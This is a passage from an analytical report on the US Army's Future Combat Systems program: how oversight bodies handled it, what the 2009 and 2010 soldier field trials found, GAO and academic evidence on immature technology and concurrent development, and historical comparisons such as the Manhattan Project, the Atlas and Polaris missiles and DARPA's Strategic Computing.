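Yakovac's own chronology weakens the first claim. A defense company already working on FCS proposed the integrator idea in an unsolicited briefing in early summer 2001, and suggested itself for the job. Yakovac had never heard of such an arrangement, and learned only later that the Army's leaders had tentatively accepted it. They approved a search for an integrator in September, two months before the Army finished its first statement of what FCS had to do. Boeing won the contract in March 2002, and Yakovac says the case for an integrator became clear at a meeting that June. The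 detailed requirements came too late to have caused the decision, though they may have confirmed it.

Yakovac was right that the Army owned the document. But the contract text he reprints told Boeing to help define the brigade's design and the requirements that, by his account, justified hiring the company. Boeing also had to prepare the paperwork for the Milestone B review, which RAND says the government normally does itself.

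The Pentagon defended the same contract on nearly opposite grounds. In May 2007 it told GAO that the arrangement was typical of a major program because Boeing did a substantial part of the development work, including the software.

Yakovac's evidence on cost and schedule was two scores from June 2007, 100 percent for cost and 99.2 percent for schedule. Such scores compare finished work with the current plan, and 100 means they match. RAND found similar scores through most of the program and attributed them to managers repeatedly changing the plan. A program could be years behind its original schedule and still score well after managers moved its deadlines. The system also gave 25 companies' reports equal weight, so trouble with a vital part could disappear in the average. For both reasons, overseers who relied on these figures would have thought FCS was healthy.

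Some of his advice holds up better. He had visited the missile defense and space station programs, where confusion over the government's role had led to duplicated work, and he had the Army and Boeing agree on principles before they settled the contract. He also answered the worry about testing by pointing out that a senior official from the Army's test community directed the joint test organization. But his chart of that organization lists a three-member board, and two of the members, the Army's and Boeing's program managers, were responsible for making FCS succeed. The third was the general in charge of Army testing.

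### The Secretary of Defense's office

The Secretary of Defense's staff were better placed to be skeptical, since they had not designed the program. The under secretary for acquisition approved FCS for full development in May 2003, although he recognized that it was immature. He ordered a second review in 18 months and gave the Army a list of tasks to complete first. GAO found that the review never took place.

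The office also passed up a later chance to step in. The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Secretary of Defense to reassess a program, and certify it to Congress, if its cost per unit rises too far. GAO reported that FCS costs had risen 76 percent by the Army's figures. The Pentagon attributed nearly all of the increase to changes in the program's scope, which it did not count, so the Secretary did not have to certify the program. Some of the scope had changed, but GAO thought that other changes were corrections to a poor original plan. A reassessment would have been most useful in those cases.

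In 2006 GAO recommended a formal decision, after the preliminary design review, on whether to continue the program. The Defense Department agreed to meet then but would not commit to making a decision. Its next planned decision was on production, and GAO thought that by then little could be changed short of cancelling the program. Kenneth Krieg, then the under secretary, called the use of an integrator "experimental" in Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

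The office became more active in August 2008, five years after the approval, when the under secretary set criteria for the coming review and told the Army to develop FCS in stages. GAO had already called the office's approach to the review serious and encouraging.

### Independent review teams

The program manager and the Pentagon's research director both used teams of outside experts to check the technology ratings. RAND found problems with the teams' membership and capabilities, and officials questioned whether reviewers had enough expertise, independence or standing. These qualities were hard to combine because many of the people who understood mobile military networks best probably worked for the Army, its contractors or their rivals. A team that the program manager had convened was also not fully independent of him.

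The teams sometimes disagreed with the Army. In 2008, for example, they questioned its ratings of three network technologies. Their larger weakness was that a bad rating had no automatic consequence. In 2003 the Pentagon approved full development even though independent reviewers had rated most of the critical technologies below TRL 6.

Outside scrutiny could also make managers more secretive. RAND reports that the managers of FCS and of the JTRS radios kept the two programs' engineers from talking to each other because they feared that news of technical trouble would reach outsiders. FCS engineers struggled for several years to find out how the radios were progressing.

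### Congress

Congress cut the program's budget, which contributed to the Army's decision in 2007 to drop four systems. But a budget cut is a crude way to correct a program, because it forces managers to do less without showing them which part is failing. The Army cut robots and drones while keeping the heavy vehicles.

The yearly audits gave Congress more precise findings to act on. After the Pentagon declined to promise a firm decision on the program, Congress required one in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007. Within 120 days of the preliminary design review, the Secretary of Defense had to hold a go/no-go review and report whether the program should continue, change or end. He also had to report whether the need for FCS was valid, whether the Army could develop and build it with the money available, and whether demonstrations, rather than simulations, had shown that the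 concept would work.

GAO reported that in 2008 Congress extended the demand for demonstrations to the software and asked whether the planned network demonstrations would be realistic enough to inform major decisions. The Pentagon's criteria still did not include the test of the concept. Congress was not always cautious either, since it had also ordered the Army to build the cannon early.

### Which checks changed a decision

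| Date | What changed | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | The Army agreed to a standard contract | McCain and his subcommittee |
| October 2006 | A go/no-go review became compulsory | Congress, following GAO's recommendation |
| January 2007 | The Army cut FCS from 18 systems to 14 | Budget pressure, including cuts by Congress |
| August 2008 | The Pentagon told the Army to develop FCS in stages | The under secretary, preparing for the review |
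| April 2009 | Gates cancelled the manned vehicles | Gates, before the review took place |

Only the first of these changes came within two years of the start of full development, when changing course would have cost least, and it concerned the contract rather than the technology. The review planned for late 2004 was probably the best missed opportunity. By then the Army's own figures showed every version of the manned vehicles exceeding the weight limit, and the program had spent only a small part of its eventual $14 billion. The under secretary might still have let FCS continue, but he would have had to decide knowing that the vehicles were too heavy.

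GAO's influence on the cancellation is harder to judge. Gates's reasons overlapped with its findings, especially on vehicle design and fees, but he also gave heavy weight to the wars, which GAO's reports had covered less. The audits' clearest effect was to persuade Congress to set a deadline for a decision, and Gates made his own decision before it arrived.

### Limits on integrators and the 2009 reform act

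Congress began restricting lead systems integrators while FCS was still running. The authorization act for fiscal year 2007 barred an integrator from having a direct financial interest in building any part of the system it was integrating, with exceptions for work won through competition. The next year's act stopped the Pentagon from hiring new integrators for major systems after October 1, 2010, but neither law removed Boeing from FCS.

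The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act became law on May 22, 2009, between Gates's announcement and the formal end of FCS. It covered all major weapon programs, and several of its provisions address problems that FCS had shown clearly:

- A program had to complete its preliminary design review before Milestone B. FCS held its review six years after.
- A new director of cost assessment, whom the Senate had to confirm, took over the work of the Pentagon's independent cost estimators. Programs also had to disclose how confident they were in their estimates.
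- The Pentagon's research director had to assess the maturity of critical technologies regularly and report to Congress each year.
- A program whose unit costs rose past the critical Nunn-McCurdy limit would end unless the Secretary of Defense certified that it should continue.
- The Pentagon had to write stricter rules on conflicts of interest, including those of lead systems integrators.

Under these rules, FCS would have needed a waiver to enter full development in May 2003. The act allowed one if the Pentagon could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives, but the Pentagon had to explain the waiver to Congress. The Army would surely have asked for one, since its leaders were presenting FCS as the future of the whole service.

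## Field trials: what soldiers found when they used the equipment

Most judgments about FCS rested on documents, simulations and engineers' demonstrations. The exception was the spin-outs, early pieces of equipment meant for existing brigades, which soldiers used on mock missions in the desert between 2008 and 2010. These trials are the closest thing to an experiment in the FCS record, and they continued for more than a year after the Pentagon ended the main program.

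### The test unit and its stand-in radios

In 2006 the Army created the Army Evaluation Task Force, which worked from Fort Bliss, Texas. By 2010 it belonged to the 1st Armored Division. One of its colonels told Rodriguez (2010), in *White Sands setting for modernization test*, that most of the soldiers in that year's main test had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. The unit tried six items:

- **Network kit:** radios and a computer on a truck, to collect images from the other devices and pass them to other units and headquarters
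- **Small drone:** a gasoline-powered aircraft that could hover, fly for 40 minutes and go up to four kilometers away, and that soldiers were supposed to carry in two packs of up to 56 pounds each
- **Small robot:** the remote-controlled vehicle for searching buildings and tunnels
- **Tactical ground sensors:** devices that soldiers placed by hand around a base to detect people and vehicles
- **Urban ground sensors:** small cameras and intrusion alarms to leave behind in buildings and caves
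- **Missile launcher:** the box of 15 missiles for hitting targets up to 40 kilometers away

Much of this equipment was unfinished. All three tests in 2008 used a substitute for the handheld JTRS radio and early models of the vehicle radios. The drone and the robot appeared only in the last test, which the Army had cut to two days, and the drone was also a substitute. According to GAO, the Army planned to use 16 vehicle radios in the main 2009 test, four of which would match the production version. Test officials and soldiers said the substitutes made it hard to judge the equipment's performance or to work out tactics for it.

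The task force was still useful because its soldiers found problems with the ground sensors' range and battery life. The Army began redesigning the sensors but did not expect the final versions until February 2010, two months after the planned production decision.

### The 2009 test and the decision to produce anyway

A limited user test is an early trial in which soldiers use equipment on realistic missions, so that officials have some evidence before deciding on production. The first such test of the infantry equipment after the cancellation ran from August 25 to September 12, 2009, at Fort Bliss. A company-size unit carried out attack, defense and stability missions in four 96-hour scenarios.

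The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges such trials independently of the Army, found no item ready for combat. It most often measured the average number of hours between "system aborts", failures that make an item unusable. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* gives the drone's average as 1.5 hours, against a requirement of 23. The ground sensors had poor connections, short range and bad images. The robot was useful for examining buildings and suspected bombs, but its radio link did not reach the required 1,000 meters.

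The Army had intended platoons and companies to carry the drone with them, but the battalion gathered all the drones at one launch site, which it called "team airport". DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1 Class I Block 0* also reports that the system cut down the drone's pictures to fit through the network, which left them unusable at battalion headquarters, and that some took up to 24 hours to arrive.

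The Army's own test command was more favorable. It judged the items it could assess to be effective and survivable, with limitations, but too unreliable to be suitable for use. GAO put the drone's reliability at about five hours, but even that was less than a quarter of the requirement.

On December 24, 2009, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved production for one brigade, including 81 network kits. He acknowledged that the network was immature and the reliability shortfalls were large, but he wanted to get useful equipment to soldiers at war. The Army described the reliability improvements it needed as a "steep climb". Pentagon policy called for testing production-standard equipment first, and GAO pointed out that nobody had designated any of these items as urgent.

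The decision repeated a practice of the main program, but with better safeguards. It covered one of nine planned brigades, and the Pentagon required monthly reliability reports and another review after more testing. However, the Pentagon did not set a minimum standard for buying more.

### The missile launcher

Soldiers handled the launcher in the 2009 test, but contractors and test staff fired it because, Defense Media Network reported, the Army had not yet certified it as safe for soldiers. By September 2009, eight of 13 missile flights (62 percent) had succeeded, according to DOT&E's report on the launcher. The requirement was 85 percent, though the missile did not have to meet it until after a later operational test. Thirteen flights is a small sample, but a missile with a true success rate of 85 percent would do this badly in only about one in 30 such series.

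The Army then planned for soldiers to fire six missiles in early 2010. Only two hit their targets. In *Details Emerge On Army's Failed NLOS-LS Missile* (2010), David Duma, a senior DOT&E official, put the missile's overall reliability at 61 percent. New navigation software had caused six of the seven aborts in the latest tests, which suggests that engineers could have fixed some of the trouble. The infrared seeker was a harder problem. Missiles using it hit in five of 11 attempts, and the missile needed the seeker to find targets by itself in autonomous mode.

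The Pentagon cancelled the launcher in May 2010 on the Army's recommendation. The stated reason was that it was not cost-effective, since the Army had other precise weapons. Defense Media Network's *The Army's Way Ahead* reports that howitzers took over the job. The test failures probably made the decision easier, but the Pentagon might have cancelled even a perfectly reliable missile because it was not cost-effective.

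### The 2010 test

The second limited user test, larger than the first, took place in September 2010 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A battalion took part, and two of its companies used the equipment. Rodriguez reported more than 800 soldiers from the task force and 385 other participants, including Army civilians and contractors. The troops went through three 96-hour scenarios, and part of the test took place in a mock Afghan village.

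The contractors had spent the year fixing faults, and in July the Army had run a technical test to check the fixes. The table gives the average hours between system aborts that DOT&E recorded, including those in its reports on individual items.

| Item | Required | 2009 user test | July 2010 technical test | September 2010 user test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 23 | 1.5 | 107 | 3.1 |
| Small robot | 42 | Well short | 339 | 178 |
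| Tactical ground sensors | 127 | Short | 595 | 308 |
| Urban ground sensors | 105 | Short | 503 | 157 |
| Network kit | 112 | 33 | Short | 79 |

DOT&E expects equipment to do better in technical tests, where conditions are simpler. The robot and the sensors were a third to a half as reliable when soldiers used them in the field as they had been in July, but they still exceeded the requirement. The drone was only 3 percent as reliable as it had been in July. Judged by the July figure alone, it was more than four times as reliable as required.

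The drone had no fuel gauge, so the operator had to estimate how much fuel was in the tank and type the number into the controller. DOT&E linked four of the drone's 19 aborts to fueling, and all four ended in crashes. The Army's early rating of the ducted fan as mature did not cover the fuel system.

Soldiers never carried the drone in backpacks during the test because it was heavy and bulky. An enemy could hear it from two kilometers away and see it from four kilometers, which was as far as it could fly.

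### Equipment that worked and was little use

The Army test command found that four of the five items in the 2010 test met their reliability requirements, according to GAO's 2011 testimony. DOT&E counted only three because it judged that the network kit had not met its requirements. The command also found that all five items met most of their performance requirements, but it rated only the robot as effective and suitable for military use.

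The soldiers' experience explains the difference:

- **Ground sensors:** DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* found them reliable but heavy, slow to set out and hard to hide. Their images were often too dark or blurry to use.
- **Network kit:** It took between 25 minutes and 10 hours to start up fully. One of its radio modes was so undependable that leaders went back to their old radios to command their units. Of about 4,000 sensor images, the kits forwarded five to higher headquarters, as DOT&E reported.
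- **Small robot:** Soldiers used it successfully on a range of missions, but almost always without the network. DOT&E found that they set up the robot's network connection on four of 35 taskings and sent one image. Its range was still too short.

The most successful piece of FCS equipment was one that soldiers could use by itself, even though the program was built on the idea that connecting the equipment would make each piece more valuable.

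Army officials asked GAO how equipment could meet so many requirements and be of so little use. GAO suggested as a possible explanation that the requirements came from the original FCS design. The Army had compared a complete FCS brigade with existing brigades and concluded that the FCS brigade would be better, but when it moved a few items into ordinary infantry brigades, it did not analyze whether each was worth having there. This explanation fits what happened to the sensors and the kit. It also points to a problem that better technology would not have solved, because a sensor can detect what its requirement specifies and still take more effort to use than its pictures are worth to a platoon.

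In February 2011 the acquisition chief accepted the Army's decision to end development of all the items. He approved production of two sets of the robot and told the Army to consider buying more under a separate program. He also approved one more brigade's worth of network kits, although the Army had said the kit was not a viable, affordable, long-term solution. Each kit cost almost $800,000. GAO questioned why the Army needed up to 181 of them when the 2010 test had used about 15. The Army also dropped a planned second package of equipment after paying contractors more than $912 million for work on it between March and December 2010.

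The trials changed decisions, which makes them one of the more effective checks on FCS. They might have done so a year earlier, since DOT&E's 2009 findings had already given the Pentagon good reason to wait. The 2010 results mainly removed the argument that better reliability would be enough.

### What became of the unmanned systems

| System | Did soldiers try it in the user tests? | Status by March 2011 |
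|---|---|---|
| Small robot | Yes | Approved for production in small numbers |
| Smallest class of drone | Yes | Development ended |
| Ground sensors | Yes | Development ended |
| Missile launcher | Yes | Cancelled in May 2010 |
| Two middle classes of drone | No | Stopped in 2007 |
| Largest class of drone | No | Ended by early 2010 |
| MULE, cargo and mine-clearing versions | No | Ended by early 2010 |
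| MULE, armed version | No | Moved to another Army office, future undecided |
| Large Armed Robotic Vehicle | No | Returned to research laboratories in 2007 |

A soldier steered the only ground robot that went into production, though the Army had first hoped for robots that drove themselves. The MULE, which was supposed to drive itself over open country, never reached the user tests. Neither did the Autonomous Navigation System that was to guide it, so the tests give no evidence about how well the system drove. The system lost much of its purpose when the Army ended two of the three MULE versions.

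The MULE's weight may not have been the reason, since the Army had closed that issue in October 2008. By 2011 the Army was still considering a robot to carry a squad's equipment, which GAO thought looked much like the cargo MULE, and an armed robot for reconnaissance and direct fire. It had also been drafting, for almost two years, the separate comparisons with alternatives that it had skipped for the individual FCS systems.

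Some of the software outlasted the program too. The Army moved Boeing's common operating environment to a government laboratory for further work. It also planned to test new network equipment in regular field trials, starting with a large one in June 2011.

### What the trials could not test

The trials give good evidence about single items and small units but little about an FCS brigade. The soldiers rode in existing trucks, not light vehicles that depended on information for protection. The trials also used only about fifteen network kits, far fewer than the thousands of radios and other nodes in a brigade. The 2009 test used so many prototype and substitute radios that DOT&E could not judge how the equipment would perform under electronic attack.

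A defender of FCS could reasonably object that the tests evaluated parts of the system separately when they were designed to work together. Only five of 4,000 images were forwarded, but that might just mean that an infantry battalion had little use for still pictures. DOT&E found that the sensors' information was of limited use above company level. In a complete FCS brigade, the same sensor might have found targets for a cannon.

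But the objection does not justify the spin-out plan, which assumed the pieces would be useful separately. It also leaves the case for the whole brigade dependent on simulations. The drone and the network kit would have had to work much better in a brigade that relied on them for protection than they did in a battalion that could fall back on its old radios.

The user tests also lacked a comparison group. The Pentagon had ordered one for the operational test planned for 2011, in which a brigade with the new equipment would compete against one equipped as usual, but it cancelled the program before then. After that, only the network kit was still due for trials to find out whether it made a brigade better off.

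## Comparison with other government technology programs

Like its field trials, the FCS program had no comparison group, so nobody can test whether it would have done better with mature radios and armor. The next best evidence comes from other government programs, which can show whether starting with immature technology usually leads to trouble and whether any program has succeeded that way.

### Behind the 4.8 and 34.9 percent

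The usual evidence that immature technology raises development costs comes from GAO's March 2006 assessment of 52 weapon programs. GAO found that development costs grew by an average of 4.8 percent in programs that began with mature technologies and 34.9 percent in the others. It counted a program's technologies as mature only if every critical one had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 7 when full development began. Satellites needed only TRL 6, because testing in space is difficult.

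The 4.8 percent figure describes only about three programs, which GAO did not list. GAO had ratings for the start of development for only 30 programs, and 10 percent of them were mature.

GAO also gave expensive programs more weight. The Joint Strike Fighter and FCS, which both started with immature technologies, made up more than half the projected cost of the 26 programs that GAO could follow from the start. The 34.9 percent figure therefore probably reflects FCS in part, so it is weak independent evidence about FCS. GAO gave both weighted and unweighted averages for the increase in cost per weapon, including each weapon's share of development. Weighted by program cost, the increase was under 1 percent for mature programs and nearly 27 percent for the others. Unweighted, it was 2.8 and 19.8 percent, so the gap was about a third smaller.

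A single program can still dominate such totals. In 2025 GAO reported that cost estimates for 30 major programs had risen by $49.3 billion in a year, and the Air Force's Sentinel missile accounted for 73 percent of the increase.

Program offices supplied the technology ratings, and GAO did not check most of them. GAO acknowledged that it could not always determine how mature a technology had been years earlier. Offices whose programs had overrun might well have remembered their technology as less ready than it had seemed at the time, because that would help explain the overrun.

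GAO repeated the comparison in March 2007, with similar results.

| | 2006 assessment | 2007 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that started with all technologies at TRL 7 | 10% | 16% |
| Development cost growth, all technologies at TRL 7 | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Development cost growth, all technologies at TRL 6 or above | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| Development cost growth, some technologies below TRL 7 | 34.9% | 32.3% |
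| Average delay, all technologies at TRL 7 | – | Under 1 month |
| Average delay, some technologies below TRL 7 | – | Over 20 months |

The ordering was consistent with GAO's rule in both years, but the two samples overlapped heavily, so the second is not an independent test. Average growth for programs that met the Pentagon's looser standard, TRL 6, fell by more than half in a year, which shows how much these averages depend on a few programs.

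### Are the harder programs simply less mature?

Even a large and accurate sample would not show that immature technology causes overruns. Suppose that ambitious programs overrun by 35 percent and simple ones by 5 percent, whatever the state of their technology. Suppose also that ambitious programs nearly always start with immature technology, because they need things that nobody has built yet. A comparison like GAO's would then produce almost the same figures, although making an ambitious program wait for its technology to mature would save nothing.

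GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) named inflexible performance requirements as one reason why immature technologies got into weapon programs. Program managers then had to build on those technologies and count on their maturing in time. A demanding requirement could therefore cause both the immaturity and the overrun. To separate the effect of immaturity from that of difficulty, researchers would have to compare programs of similar difficulty. Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues have argued that studies of overruns need to account for complexity as well as maturity.

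Daniel Katz, an engineer at George Washington University, and two co-authors came closest to an independent check in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012). They found 54 programs with enough data in GAO's yearly assessments and picked 32. They sorted these by the maturity of their technology at the start and fitted a curve to the delays and cost growth that followed. The curve accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in both. Individual weapon programs are much less predictable than that, and the fit was probably so close because the researchers grouped programs with the same maturity, which hides the differences within each group.

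Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* that technology maturity, by GAO's standard, affected delays but not costs. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings that are ready, affected both. In his dissertation, Katz also found no evidence that the Pentagon's own looser guidance on maturity made any difference to cost or schedule.

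One possible reason a late program would not also cost more is that its managers protect their budget by cutting what they deliver, as the FCS managers did when they moved software features to later packages.

*Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems* (McKeon, 2012), a smaller study, casts doubt on the measures themselves. It followed eight programs through nine years of GAO assessments. Six had significant delays and overruns after rating their technologies mature, and McKeon concluded that TRLs were not a good indicator of performance. GAO's rule is about the start of a program, so this does not quite contradict it. By the time a late technology matures, engineers may already have designed a weapon around the wrong size or weight. But McKeon also found that the share of finished drawings often fell after reaching 98 percent or more, and that some of the figures were suspiciously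 round. These findings weaken the case for using finished drawings, the measure that performed best in Katz's research.

These studies provide stronger evidence linking immature technology to delay than to cost. FCS fits this pattern, since the Army postponed its production decision by more than five years. It is still unknown how much shorter a delay would have been if the same ambitious program had started later.

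### Overlap between development and production

FCS also planned to start production before finishing testing, and the evidence that such overlap is generally harmful is even weaker. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, examined 14 weapons that the Pentagon developed in the 1970s. It measured overlap as the share of the first operational testing that a program planned to finish after production was approved.

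| Planned overlap | Programs | Average overlap | Latest cost of each weapon, as a share of the original estimate | Delay, as a share of the planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Costs tended to rise with overlap, but overlap explained about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. With only 14 programs, a link that weak could easily arise by chance. One weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, cost more than five times its original estimate, and without it the average for the high-overlap group falls to 208 percent, close to the low group's 193. The costs also include 1970s inflation, which raises the figures even for the best programs.

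Individual programs that started production before finishing testing have had mixed results. The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun went into production well before its testing was complete, and the program ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns. The Pershing I missile entered production more than two years before field testing began but still met most of its goals without significant cost growth or delay.

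*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the Navy by the research organization CNA, measured the overlap between development and production by how much of a program's development funding came in the same years as its production funding. Neither planned nor actual overlap predicted cost growth well. In one comparison, the programs that had planned little overlap did worse.

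These results probably depend partly on how managers choose which stages to overlap. If they do so mainly where they think the design is safe, the average overlapped program may do no worse than a cautious one. Birchler and colleagues also pointed out that their kind of measure does not show which parts of a weapon overlap. A shipyard can safely build a mast while engineers finish a few components for the engine room, but it should not build the mast before anyone has settled which antennas go on it. FCS overlapped the network and the armor, which everything else relied on, and this is a more specific fault than concurrency in general.

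### The same mistake in 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 programs on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. It focuses mainly on the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for weapons that the Pentagon expects to prototype or field within five years. The Pentagon intends this route for fairly mature technology, but its policy does not clearly require that maturity.

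Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the fast route with several immature technologies, some at only TRL 3 or 4. Of eight still on it, seven had technologies that needed more development before the military could use them. The count of 18 may be too low because another 11 programs started without naming any critical technologies for auditors to rate.

One of those 11 is the XM30, the Army's planned infantry fighting vehicle, which would do much the same job as the infantry carrier in FCS. It joined the fast route in 2018 but did not identify its critical technologies until seven years later, and the Army then rated several of them as immature. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also began on the fast route, and the Air Force now expects the first usable version 14 years after the program began.

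GAO contrasted these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with all its critical technologies at TRL 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. This comparison has the weakness already described, because the F-15EX updates an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s and was therefore an easier project as well as a more mature one.

Three other programs were ending or close to ending during GAO's review, but they are not simple examples of immature technology. The Army dropped the M-10 Booker armored vehicle as part of a wider effort to end purchases it considered obsolete or redundant. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with an unstable design, which fits Katz's finding about design maturity. GAO had earlier criticized the developers of the GPS satellites' control system, on which the Pentagon had spent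 over $7 billion, for not using feedback from users.

GAO's advice has changed since its FCS reports. In 2006 it wanted developers to prove the technology, then the design, then the production process. It now criticizes the Pentagon for fixing requirements years before it knows what it can build. It recommends that a program start from a broad need, deliver a "minimum viable product" (the smallest version that users would find worth having) and drop any technology that would delay it. Only 16 of 48 programs had fully adopted this approach or planned to. For FCS, it would probably have meant giving soldiers something like the small robot early and keeping the brigade-wide network in research.

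GAO recommended that the Pentagon start programs on the fast route only with mature technologies, or develop immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, as it had with GAO's recommendations on FCS in 2009.

### The Manhattan Project

The rule against overlapping development and production is hardest to defend when programs broke it and succeeded. Glass listed the atom bomb among the weapons for which the government overlapped the two stages in an emergency, and few programs have done so on a larger scale.

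In 1943 the Army began building a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through a porous barrier, although nobody had yet made a good enough barrier. Early in 1944, during construction, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, switched to a different barrier material. At a second Oak Ridge plant, which separated uranium with giant magnets, the first magnets short-circuited soon after start-up and had to go back to the manufacturer. Neither process would have come close to TRL 7 when construction started.

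The Manhattan Project survived technical setbacks because it rarely depended on one solution. It funded three industrial-scale methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. The enrichment plants eventually worked as a chain, with each feeding partly enriched uranium to the next. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos learned that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned, so they turned to implosion, which a small group there had already been studying. FCS, by contrast, had no backup for its network or vehicles.

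Engineers also allowed for unexpected problems. Du Pont, which built the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, gave them about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' design required. The first reactor stalled soon after it started in September 1944 because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. The FCS vehicle designs already exceeded their weight limit, so the designers had no such margin.

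The Manhattan Project's goal was simple to state, and its leaders could adjust almost everything else to reach it. When the bombs did not fit the B-29 bomber, the Army Air Forces modified the aircraft. The FCS designers, by contrast, had 560 requirements and a transport plane they could not change. Los Alamos scientists had doubts about the plutonium design, so they exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 before the military used one. They judged the uranium bomb simple enough to use without a full test.

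The Manhattan Project does not contradict the rule on cost. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research, sent President Roosevelt a plan that itemized about $500 million. The project spent about $2 billion, roughly four times that amount. The government accepted the increase because it feared that Germany might build a bomb first, and its leaders had decided that time was worth more than money. The Army was never free to put time ahead of money with FCS.

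People also remember the Manhattan Project because it worked. The effort to build a nuclear-powered bomber was another ambitious project with strong military backing. The United States spent about $1 billion on it between 1946 and 1961, when President Kennedy cancelled it before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

### The ballistic missiles

The Air Force officers who developed the first American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s deliberately overlapped stages of the work, and they popularized the word "concurrency" for this approach. Under General Bernard Schriever, they designed the Atlas missile while others built its launch sites and trained its crews. The Air Force also developed a second missile, the Titan, in case Atlas failed, and hired second suppliers for major parts such as engines and guidance systems.

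Planners of the Atlas missile relaxed its most important requirement, accuracy, before the crash program began. Early in 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that new thermonuclear warheads would be light and powerful enough to make great accuracy unnecessary. It recommended letting the missile miss by two or three nautical miles instead of about 1,500 feet. This allowed a much smaller missile, and the designers cut the number of engines from five to three. The Army, by contrast, did not relax the 19-ton limit for FCS vehicles before starting that program.

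The Navy made a similar trade with Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. It wanted a range of 1,500 nautical miles but accepted about 1,200 in the first version and extended the range in the next. The first armed submarine went on patrol in November 1960, about three years ahead of the original date. Submarines had to come closer to their targets because of the shorter range, but the missile was still useful. The Navy's approach fits RAND's later advice to write requirements so that partial success has value.

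Neither the Army nor the Air Force had all the expertise it needed in-house. The Air Force hired a company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work on Atlas, much as the Army hired Boeing, but it barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making the missile's hardware. This reduced the company's conflict of interest, since it had less reason to protect a supplier's work. Critics in Congress still objected to the company's privileged position, and the Air Force later moved much of the work to a nonprofit corporation.

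The speed led to problems later. The early Atlas missiles were unreliable, and the Air Force retired them all by 1965, about six years after the first became operational. In the 1960s the Navy discovered that a faulty safety device could have stopped many of its first Polaris warheads from exploding. Missiles can deter an attack even if some are duds, because an enemy cannot know which ones will fail. The crew of a light vehicle that relies on a network for protection has much less room for error.

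### Strategic Computing and the driverless vehicle

The closest precedent in artificial intelligence is Strategic Computing, a program DARPA announced in 1983, 20 years before FCS entered full development. Its goal was to advance machine intelligence and the computers needed for it, and DARPA asked for about $600 million over the first five years. Japan had recently announced its own plan for intelligent computers, and fear of falling behind helped DARPA win support in Congress.

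The plan worked backward from three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy's commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected these concrete goals to drive the underlying research. Each application had dated milestones and depended on advances in vision, reasoning software and computer hardware that had not yet been made. The vehicle was first to follow a road and then to avoid obstacles. By the early 1990s it was supposed to plan its own route and cross tens of kilometers of open country at the speed of a crewed vehicle.

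The defense contractor Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a large eight-wheeled machine with a video camera and a laser scanner. In its first demonstration, in 1985, it followed a road for about a kilometer at roughly walking pace. Within two years it reached about 20 kilometers per hour on roads. In 1987 researchers from Hughes, another contractor, used it for the first cross-country drive guided by a map and sensors, which covered about 600 meters at around 3 kilometers per hour.

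These were real advances, and the vehicle met some of its early milestones. But shadows and changes in the light could make its vision system lose the edge of a road that it had followed without trouble earlier in the day. Fixed demonstration dates also pushed the contractor toward methods that would work on a familiar test track, although the Army needed methods that would work anywhere.

DARPA cut back Strategic Computing in the late 1980s. Congress was reducing budgets, and Jacob Schwartz, the new head of the agency's computing office, doubted that artificial intelligence was the most promising use of the money. DARPA stopped funding the land vehicle as a separate project. The program continued on a smaller scale until 1993. By then it had spent about $1 billion, and DARPA had turned most of its attention to high-performance computing.

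Like FCS, the vehicle had goals that the technology could not meet by the planned dates. It had two of the advantages of the Manhattan Project and the missile programs: one measurable task at a time and an agency with technical expertise. Those advantages were not enough, because management could not make up for the lack of a reliable way for a computer to interpret what a camera saw. Driverless vehicles did not complete DARPA's long desert course until 2005, more than 20 years after the plan.

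But the failure cost far less than that of FCS, because the vehicle was still research. The Army had not designed a brigade around it or planned factories to build it, so DARPA could stop without disrupting other programs. After the demonstrations ended, Carnegie Mellon University, which had worked on vision for the program, kept developing its own self-driving vans, and its Robotics Institute later helped build the Autonomous Navigation System for FCS.

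## Today's military drone and autonomy programs

FCS tried to make a whole brigade's equipment work together from the start. The Pentagon's best-known drone effort of recent years started with a nearly opposite plan to buy large numbers of cheap machines and get them to units within two years. Its results are a partial test of whether an agency can avoid the FCS pattern by attempting less at once.

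### Replicator

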